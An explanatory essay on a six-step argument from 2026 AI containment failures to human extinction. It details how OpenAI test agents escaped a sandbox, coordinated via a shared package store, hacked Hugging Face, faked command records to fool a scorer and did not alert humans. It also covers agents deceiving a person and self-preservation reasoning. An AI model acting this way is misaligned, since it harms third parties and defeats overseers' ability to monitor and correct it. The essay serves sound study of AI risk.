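# From AI containment failures to claims of human extinction: how the argument works and how it is disputed

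## The argument in six steps

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that AI systems it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers saw this as the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long worried about, although the immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, then reviewed its own tests and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Campaigners, researchers and some heads of AI companies now cite these incidents to support the much larger claim that people could permanently lose control of AI and that everyone could die as a result.

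Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, states the conclusion bluntly in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. He writes that if anyone builds AI smarter than humans with methods like the current ones, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die." He told DT Next, an Indian newspaper, that the Hugging Face attack was "in a sense, GPT's first felony" and that nobody has yet worked out how to make AI care about humanity.

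The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that even if machines were trying to take over the world and were far more intelligent than humans, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every person. He complains that he has never seen anyone on the other side do so with any sophistication.

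Soares and Marcus disagree about the later steps of a long chain of reasoning, while much of the public dispute since July has been about the earlier steps.

### Agents, tests and safeguards

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human input between steps. For example, a chatbot asked why a program crashes will explain the cause, while an agent will open the files, edit the code, run the program, and repeat these steps until the crash is fixed or it stops without a fix.

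Developers put agents through evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations measure skills that would be dangerous outside the test, such as breaking into software, so testers run them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from reaching other systems. Pueyo (2026), in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, compares the sandbox to a locked room where a student sits an exam. Developers may also switch off some of the model's safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitors that normally prevent harmful acts, because they learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try.

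A containment failure is any case in which a system acts outside the limits its operators meant to set. A break-out is a containment failure in which the system itself got past a working barrier, so it doesn't include cases where the barrier was missing or broken. Anthropic, for instance, blames its three cases on a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation that has ranked loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

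Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It can be minor or serious. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in the field, gives flattery as an example. Developers train models partly on human approval, and people sometimes approve of hearing what they want to hear, so the model learns to please people when it should inform them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio places the break-outs of 2026 in the same broad history of systems behaving in unintended ways.

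According to Bengio, as summarised in TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), verbs such as "pursues" and "tries" describe a system's observable behaviour, which training has produced, and do not imply consciousness or humanlike intention. This is his answer to the objection that software wants nothing. A chess program "tries" to win in this sense, and one can predict its moves by assuming that it will, without taking a view on its inner life.

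### Boxes, paperclips and instrumental goals

The worry is as old as the field. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and less than a decade later another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would seek their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. One old proposal for preventing this is to isolate the machine and let it communicate only by answering questions on a screen.

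Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares now leads, tested that answer in 2002 with a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment. He played a confined AI. A volunteer played the gatekeeper, who had to keep talking with him by text for at least two hours and could win simply by refusing to let him out. The first two gatekeepers both let him out. Yudkowsky reported three further games for higher stakes, of which he won one and lost two. He never published the conversations, so nobody can check what persuaded the gatekeepers, and five games with volunteers are weak evidence. The games did shift attention from the technical barriers around an AI to the people who guard it.

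The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave confinement a more systematic treatment in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the title being his word for an intellect that far exceeds the human one in practically every domain. A perfectly sealed box is useless, he pointed out, because its owners built the system to get something from it, and every channel that lets answers out is a possible way to influence the world. He also saw a problem with testing. A system clever enough to recognise a test has a reason to behave well until its owners release it, whatever its goals are, so good conduct in a sandbox proves little about conduct outside. (The argument from the 2026 incidents starts from the opposite observation, bad conduct during a test, and Bostrom's point does not settle how much that proves.)

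Bostrom's best-known explanation of why a confined system would pursue anything harmful is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment from 2003. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) retells a deliberately absurd version in which a stationery company instructs a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI ends up converting all available matter, including human bodies, into paperclips or machinery for making them. It has no malice towards people, but its goal takes no account of human welfare, and human bodies are made of atoms it can use. The thought experiment is meant to show that an AI could cause this disaster without hating humans, and it offers no evidence that any real system will behave this way. O'Connell, who spent months among Bostrom's circle a decade ago, was never persuaded by the thought experiment.

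For some years the story was out of favour even among people who worry about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on a widely read blog, attributes this to the way large language models learn. They predict text, which in practice looks like imitating people, and an imitator of nice people did not seem to have a goal it could push too far. The essay argues that agents bring the problem back, because developers now also train models to succeed at long tasks. OpenAI's agents were "only doing what they were told" in roughly the same sense as the paperclip machine.

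Underneath the paperclips lies a more general thesis, instrumental convergence: very different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued for a version of it in 2008, and Bostrom gave the thesis its name in 2012. His list of such aims includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own abilities and gaining resources. The reasoning for the first of these is short. Let $G$ be whatever the system is supposed to bring about. For nearly any $G$,

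$$P(G \mid \text{the system keeps running}) > P(G \mid \text{someone switches it off}).$$

So a system that picks its actions by how much they raise the chance of $G$ has a reason to avoid being switched off, whether $G$ is making paperclips, curing malaria or getting a high mark in an exam. By the same reasoning, it has a motive to acquire money and computing power, because having more of them makes $G$ more likely. Nobody needs to program a survival instinct. Bengio makes the same point in a passage that Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* quotes, and adds that the models may also learn self-preservation from the human writing they imitate, which is full of it.

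The inequality describes what would be useful to a system. It does not establish that a given system will work this out and act on it against other things it has learned, and critics of the thesis focus on this point.

### Catastrophe and extinction

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm from which humanity could recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe unprecedented in modern times, but it would leave more than seven billion people to rebuild. An outcome could also be existential without killing anyone. The "permanent human disempowerment" that 80,000 Hours fears would be an example if people lived on but never again decided their own future.

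Forecasters who answer the two questions separately give quite different numbers. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study of 89 "superforecasters" (people with a better than average record of prediction) and other experts. They put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of the population in a catastrophe by the end of the century at 2.1%, and the chance that it causes extinction by then at 0.38%, less than a fifth as much. A group of nine forecasters gave 30.5%, but that was the chance of most of humanity dying by 2200. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed by the newspaper, thinks that all such figures are guesses and that their spread shows how little anyone knows. Even if she is right, a figure for catastrophe can't be used as a figure for extinction.

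Press coverage often fails to distinguish global catastrophe from human extinction. The Korea Times lists routes to a "global catastrophe", including a lethal pathogen, governments manipulated into conflict and the disruption of food and energy networks, and soon afterwards quotes a 2023 statement by researchers and executives about "the risk of extinction". A reader could easily take these for routes to extinction. Reports also differ on timing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10%. Some reports present this as a forecast for 2030, others as one for the next ten years.

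### The six claims

Pueyo describes in two sentences the sequence that people have feared for years, in which an AI escapes onto the internet, nobody can control it, and it then neutralises humanity or kills everyone. The argument from a report about a failed test to that outcome depends on six claims.

1. The event happened as reported. Logs, forensic records and outside investigators can confirm or correct this: what the agents did, what part people played, and what the company knew and when.

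2. The event reveals how the system tends to act. A single episode could be a fluke, or the plain execution of a badly worded instruction. This claim calls for evidence about why the agents acted as they did and whether they would do it again.

3. The tendency is not a product of the test. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards off, and by the account of 80,000 Hours roughly a third of the tasks were impossible by accident. The relevant evidence is conduct in ordinary work, with the safeguards on.

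4. The tendency will persist or worsen in more capable systems. Here one needs trends across successive models, and some reason to expect that better training will not remove the problem as abilities grow.

5. A future break-out could become a lasting loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, constrain or stop the system and cannot regain that ability. This calls for evidence about what a system would need in order to keep running against the efforts of everyone trying to shut it down.

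6. That loss could end in human extinction. The claim needs a route from a world in which people are no longer in charge to a world in which none are alive.

Evidence for one claim rarely supports the next. A complete record of every command the agents ran in July would settle the first claim without making the sixth any more or less likely. An expert on engineered pathogens might contribute a lot to the question of extinction but be unable to judge whether a sandbox was secure.

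People therefore dispute different claims in the argument. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, accepts that the event happened but disputes what it reveals. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. In his view, the agent cheated but did not go rogue. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, also accepts the event, but reads it as evidence about the developer's testing and precautions. She rejects talk of an emergent will in the software, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but doubts that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. He criticizes the sixth claim most strongly.

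Not everyone who finds the incidents alarming accepts the whole argument, either. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, draws the lesson that insiders had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers still do not know how to prevent one. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing firm Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that the attack should make people take loss of control seriously, since society does not know how to build more powerful agents fully safely. One can hold either view and still think extinction very unlikely. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, goes further, calling the incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI, which ties them to the fifth claim. The Astral Codex Ten essay insists that the July agents were misaligned, but it also reports a distinction by the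 policy writer Samuel Hammond between an AI that misbehaves, as these did, and a truly rogue one that has left its servers and acts to evade human control.

Other critics question the motives and authority of the people making the argument rather than its steps. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, holds that stories of escaping agents win press coverage and impress investors. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that the industry has set the terms of the debate, so interviewers treat people who build AI as authorities on the fate of humanity. These objections bear on how far to trust an insider's estimate of 10%. They could also bear on the first claim, since much of what the public knows about the incidents comes from the companies themselves. However, a company with a motive to exaggerate may still be reporting a real event.

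The six claims also play two different roles. The last two describe the feared outcome, and for extinction by this route one can write

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{lasting loss of control}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{lasting loss of control}).$$

The first four steps are reasons, drawn from the incidents, for raising one's estimate of the first factor on the right. They are not conditions that the outcome must meet. If the July attack turned out to be wholly an artefact of an odd test, it would lose its value as evidence, but Soares would still have whatever grounds he had when he published his conclusion in a book the year before. Someone could also accept all four steps and think lasting loss of control quite likely, yet put the second factor close to zero.

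## What the reported incidents were

The first of the six claims is that the events happened as reported. Three organizations have published accounts of the July attack. Hugging Face, the victim, wrote its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it did not know who had attacked it. OpenAI published its *Incident Technical Report* and a shorter summary on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. It worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

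The three accounts agree on the main events but differ in what else they cover. OpenAI is the only source for some of the facts most embarrassing to it.

### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", to prove it succeeded. Under the instructions, agents could use only the specified weakness and would fail if they got in any other way. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and many of the agents ran for several days.

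METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that the specified weakness cannot be exploited in 30 to 40% of the tasks. OpenAI counts 198 tasks (22%) for which none of its models had ever produced a correct answer. The two figures measure different things, because an agent can get the right flag by a forbidden route, so a task that is impossible as designed may still be counted as solved. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another in July.

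METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and used it only for internal research. METR understands that this model was not "helpful-only" (trained to comply with any request) or deliberately built to display dangerous behaviour.

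OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox with many safeguards turned off. It had disabled the filters that stop its products from helping with high-risk hacking. The tests also lacked the standing instructions that its products carry and the second model that reviews risky actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble did not run on these tests either, although the company used them for much of its other internal work. But the agents had no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI intended each of them to work alone, so what happened was a break-out in the strict sense.

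The weak point was an internal package store that many agents shared, a server running a product called Artifactory. OpenAI let agents use it because they sometimes need to install standard software, and the store could reach the internet to download packages.

### Warnings from May to July

Agents had been misusing the store for two months before the attack. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the store and failed. Four days later another agent, which also lacked a file it needed, left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. The shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing software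 was enough to do this, so they did not have to break into anything.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet. On 26 May, other OpenAI agents, in unrelated research, reached the web through another service and collected six access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They used the keys to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small relay program there. This was more than six weeks before the attack, and OpenAI says it has no evidence that the two are connected. Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

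On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the responders on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued for another week, until the volume of agent activity crashed the store late on 4 July. This time investigators found that the agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

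OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were not aware of the message board or its significance, although its own responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI largely concedes the point. Its technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary of the same date says they "should have".

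### The attack

The repair held for about a day. Shortly after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents were back on the public internet, and that evening an agent stuck on an impossible task started what became the main message board. METR found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, and some agents assigned jobs to others. They developed conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other, with mixed success.

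On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on the open internet, and turned it into a staging post. The next day an agent found 14 working keys to Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the board. OpenAI and METR give somewhat different accounts of what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face, but both trace it back to the test.

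The same agent made the first breach early on 11 July, when it got one of Hugging Face's production servers to return internal data, including credentials. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's machines, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. OpenAI says that in under 13 hours the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's server clusters.

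At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR doesn't know why, but it thinks an external process ended their runs, since agents about to exhaust their budgets would probably have told one another. The remaining agents carried on, with less activity on the board, until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

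### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with an AI system that sorts security alerts. To work out what had happened, it first tried using commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Their safety filters blocked the requests, because a defender who submits attack data looks much like an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. On 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. It did not know which model the system used, and it reported the attack to the police.

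OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own security monitoring tool raised its first alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and the alert at first seemed to concern a separate problem. Agents on the company's research systems were breaking into more of its infrastructure, and by that afternoon they had administrator control of a research cluster. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Between the first alert and that point, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

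The link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI made the link public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

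OpenAI noticed the break-out nine days after the first intrusion into Hugging Face, twelve days after the agents returned to the internet, and almost ten weeks after the first note on the message board in May, though some employees had seen parts of the problem in the meantime. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company has since improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so the claim is little evidence that they would catch a different one.

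### The damage

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts, databases and messaging platform. One agent altered a private repository and submitted a draft change to the code, which never reached a release.

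*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage stating that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test. The agents also read some technical records of search queries. Hugging Face had earlier found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, or with its published software. Many developers build on files from the site, so a hidden change to a popular model could have spread widely. The agents did, however, copy some private data into public repositories.

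eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, two of which they only read. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace its credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. None of the three accounts mentions physical harm to anyone. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. When The Record reported this, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

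### What outsiders could check

Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts recording individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

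METR is open about the limits of the arrangement. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and the break-in to OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. The investigation also did not cover the state of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response. The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from their text, but METR states that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its findings.

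The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading. METR caught these agents making mistakes, suspects that their summaries were too charitable, and cannot rule out deception. About 7% of the transcripts also contained command records that the agents under investigation had faked. All the fakes that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could have missed more convincing ones.

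These problems affect details, such as what an agent was thinking when it joined the attack or how well the group coordinated, but they barely affect the main facts. Hugging Face had logs of the intrusion and had attributed it to autonomous agents before anyone connected it with OpenAI. The credentials that OpenAI found matched ones that Hugging Face knew the attacker had taken. METR later read messages that the agents had written about the attack while it was under way. In its first disclosure, as updated on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to validate its account of what the models had done on both companies' networks.

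This also partly answers the suspicion that AI companies invent or inflate such stories to impress investors. The victim published first and called the police, neither of which an inflated story would have needed. The warnings in May and June and the events of 19 July are known mostly from OpenAI's own account. A company seeking publicity might exaggerate its agents' abilities, but it has little reason to invent an alert that its own staff let pass.

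### Anthropic's cases and other reports

Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own test runs found the three break-ins at outside organisations, which the company disclosed on 30 July. A fourth followed in September. In the first three, the misconfigured tests had left a way out, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox. These three cases are therefore weaker evidence than the OpenAI incident about whether models can defeat containment, but they are just as relevant to what models do once they can reach a real target.

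An earlier Anthropic episode often appears in the same lists, although in this case the escape attempt was requested. In April 2026 the company described a test in which testers put an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview in a sandbox and instructed it to try to escape and to send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both and then, without being asked, posted details of how it had got out on several obscure but public websites. The episode shows that the model could get out of that sandbox, but not that it would have tried without being told to.

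METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. It also refers to an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, on unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's own hacking tests. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has clarified that incidents involving the institute and Irregular, a private testing firm, were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. It is easy to count one of these events twice or to mistake several for one.

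The table gives each main crossing in the OpenAI incident its own row, because the crossings differ in ways a single row would hide. A dash means the case is not classified on that point.

| Case | Barrier broken or found open | Safeguards on or off | Crossing requested? | Real third party harmed? | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sandbox, 8–9 July | Broken | Off | No | Not by this step alone | OpenAI; METR studied the agents' conduct |
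| Application of a Modal customer, 9 July | Found open, then exploited | Off | No | Yes, the customer | OpenAI; Modal confirmed the open access |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Broken, with the help of exposed keys | Off | No | Yes | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI's research cluster, 19 July | Broken | Off | No | None reported | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three cases, disclosed 30 July | Found open | – | No | Yes, three organisations | Anthropic |
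| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Broken | – | Yes, but not the later posts | None reported | Anthropic |

"Off" in the third column refers to the filters, instructions and reviewing model described above, and does not mean that the sandbox was off.

### Errors in the retelling

The most consequential mistake is the claim that a model copied itself out of OpenAI. To do that, an agent would have had to take the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run them on a computer elsewhere. OpenAI's list of what the agents took includes no weights. The agents did run small programs on outside machines, which they had written to pass commands back and forth. Hugging Face called this arrangement "self-migrating command-and-control", which may have helped spread the rumour. The attack also lost most of its momentum when a batch of test runs ended on 12 July. This fits a model that stayed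 where it was, because copies running elsewhere would not have depended on those runs.

The attack involved hundreds of agents, most of them running on the same model, although many headlines describe a single rogue agent. The agents blocked each other's work and argued over tactics, and a few refused to take part. Headlines about a single agent also obscure how much the attack relied on agents pooling their work. One agent found the keys, another worked out how to run commands, and others extended the access.

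Some early accounts pointed to the wrong model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted the company's first description of a more capable "pre-release" model alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, and the pre-release model sounded like OpenAI's next product, Astra. The August report describes a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and Dubach records the company's correction that Astra was not involved. However, another internal model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training, did take part in the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

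Modal's platform was not hacked either. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, as saying that a customer had published an access point that let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandboxes. This is the clearest case in the July incident of a missing barrier. The agents entered through the access point and then used the customer's application for their own purposes.

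## What a break-out shows about a system's goals

The second of the six claims is that the July attack by OpenAI's agents reveals how the system tends to act. The records show what the agents did, but the claim depends on why they did it, and several quite different tendencies could lead to a single burst of bad conduct.

### Three readings of the same conduct

The agents may have been pursuing the assigned task by means that nobody intended. In that case their aim came from the instructions, and a different task would have led to different behavior. Training may instead have given the model a general drive to score well on anything that looks like a test. That aim would belong to the model, so rewording one task would not remove it. Or the agents may have had aims of their own that set them against OpenAI, and the test only gave them an opportunity to act on them.

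Internet access and stolen credentials are useful whatever the aim, so the break-in is consistent with all of these readings. Other behavior can distinguish them. Agents that only wanted to do the task as set would keep to its stated limits once they understood them, and would leave the sandbox much less often when the task was solvable. Agents driven to score well would take an interest in the grader across many kinds of task, and investigators should be able to find the training that rewarded this. Agents with an agenda would spend effort on things they don't need for a good score, such as continuing to run after the test, copying their weights elsewhere or misleading the staff in charge.

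METR had set out beforehand the questions a full inquiry into such an incident should address. According to The Decoder, they included whether investigators can trace the misbehaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful outputs), whether the agents actively deceived people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's terms with OpenAI covered deception but not the other two questions.

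### What the agents seemed to want

The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. Early commentators often assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but METR found that they could already produce the answers themselves. Within hours of the first message on the main board, agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task in the test. That route was forbidden, and after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts for it. They hoped that Hugging Face might hold the scorer's code, or records of earlier runs that showed how it worked.

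Hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to get past such a check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include one. An agent could have submitted the computed flag and received full marks.

METR used AI agents to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, while 66 wanted credentials or shared infrastructure and 21 wanted to help their peers. Most had several motives. Judged by main motive alone, about 60% wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or records. METR had no time to check the classifications closely, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the error rate would have to be very high for only a minority to have been interested in the scorer.

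These results count against the idea that the agents were just doing the task. They had been told to exploit one particular weakness, and an agent trying only to do that would have reported when it was impossible and stopped. These agents instead abandoned the task and kept trying to get a passing grade. One could object that OpenAI had made the grade part of the instructions by warning agents what would make them fail, so "pass the test" was a fair reading of the assignment. Giving the same model comparable work with no mention of a grade would settle this by showing whether it looks for a grader anyway.

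A trained drive to score well fits the evidence better. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects training on long tasks to instil aims at several levels: succeeding at the current task, repeating the kinds of action that were rewarded before, and gaining abilities that help with tasks in general. As an example of repeated actions, he cites GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model that silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use.

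The July transcripts may contain a similar trace. Agents went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions but did not try to falsify their written reasoning, which a scorer with the whole transcript could also have read. METR suggests this may be a habit from training, because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning, though the agents may also have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

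Agents often risked their own chances to help others, which fits none of the readings neatly. Some near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could permanently crash their runs, and one coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Another agent, with a very large budget left, at first worried about forfeiting its chance and then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Neither a drive to maximise one's own score nor the simplest version of instrumental convergence, in which each system tries to stay in operation, predicts this. Some of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their transcripts by seeing the flag too early, so they thought they had little to lose. The agents' training in collaboration may also have taught them to treat the group's success as their own, but METR did not investigate this.

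METR found the least support for the idea that the agents had an agenda against OpenAI. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but in every case METR saw, they wanted to trick the automated scorer. They also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. Reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak. In one of the clearest examples, an agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code "CI diagnostics", as if it were routine maintenance. The lack of stronger examples is only moderately reassuring, because METR suspected that its AI readers were too charitable, and agents with a secret plan might not write it down. These agents did, though, write down many other things that reflected badly on them.

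Two incidents outside the July attack look more like signs of an agenda. In one, reported by Reuters according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, an OpenAI agent left notes in the company's infrastructure on how models could free themselves from internal constraints, apparently for future versions of itself. It is unclear whether this was connected to the Hugging Face attack. The notes may be less sinister than they sound, because the July agents exchanged plenty of advice on getting round OpenAI's restrictions in order to earn marks.

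In the other incident, an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba opened a way through the company's firewall and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, according to *Goals Without Authors* by LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. LawZero uses the term "implicit agency" for models' tendency to act as though they had goals of their own. Mining is hard to explain as a step in an ordinary task, but instrumental convergence could explain it, so even this agent need not have had a final aim opposed to anyone.

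The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about the incidents as a whole, The Indian Express reports. They concede that companies have applied basic controls less well than the two had expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. But the agents were still working on assigned tasks and people could intervene, and Narayanan and Kapoor see little evidence so far that the agents have persistent goals of their own.

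### Agents that knew the rules

The agents seem to have known that OpenAI had not allowed them to hack Hugging Face, which makes the incident more troubling. METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described their own or other agents' conduct as unintended, and that none took the hacking to be part of the task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

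Scruples occasionally affected what the agents did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided commands that could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked on the message board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the third agent complied. These were exceptions, and no agent told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

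Alexander describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos came across the answer key while taking a test on a misconfigured machine. Anthropic happened to be running a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and its output described plans for hiding the model's actions. Alexander takes this as proof that an AI can know it is breaking the rules and proceed anyway. This is one case, and the tool's translation may be inaccurate, but the evidence is useful because it does not rely on the model's written reasoning, which is an imperfect guide to what goes on inside it.

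Knowingly breaking a rule does not show that a system has an agenda, just as a driver who knowingly speeds usually has nothing against the police. But the evidence does make it doubtful that clearer instructions would have prevented the attack, since the agents understood the instruction and overrode it.

An agent can deceive people in order to complete an assigned task. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes hacking tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. The institute counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent invented identities to press a real person into approving malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. METR found little concealment of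 this kind in July. Even so, the agent was still working on the challenge the institute had set. Some of the institute's prompts contained mistakes, but impossible tasks don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because in some runs they overstepped their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

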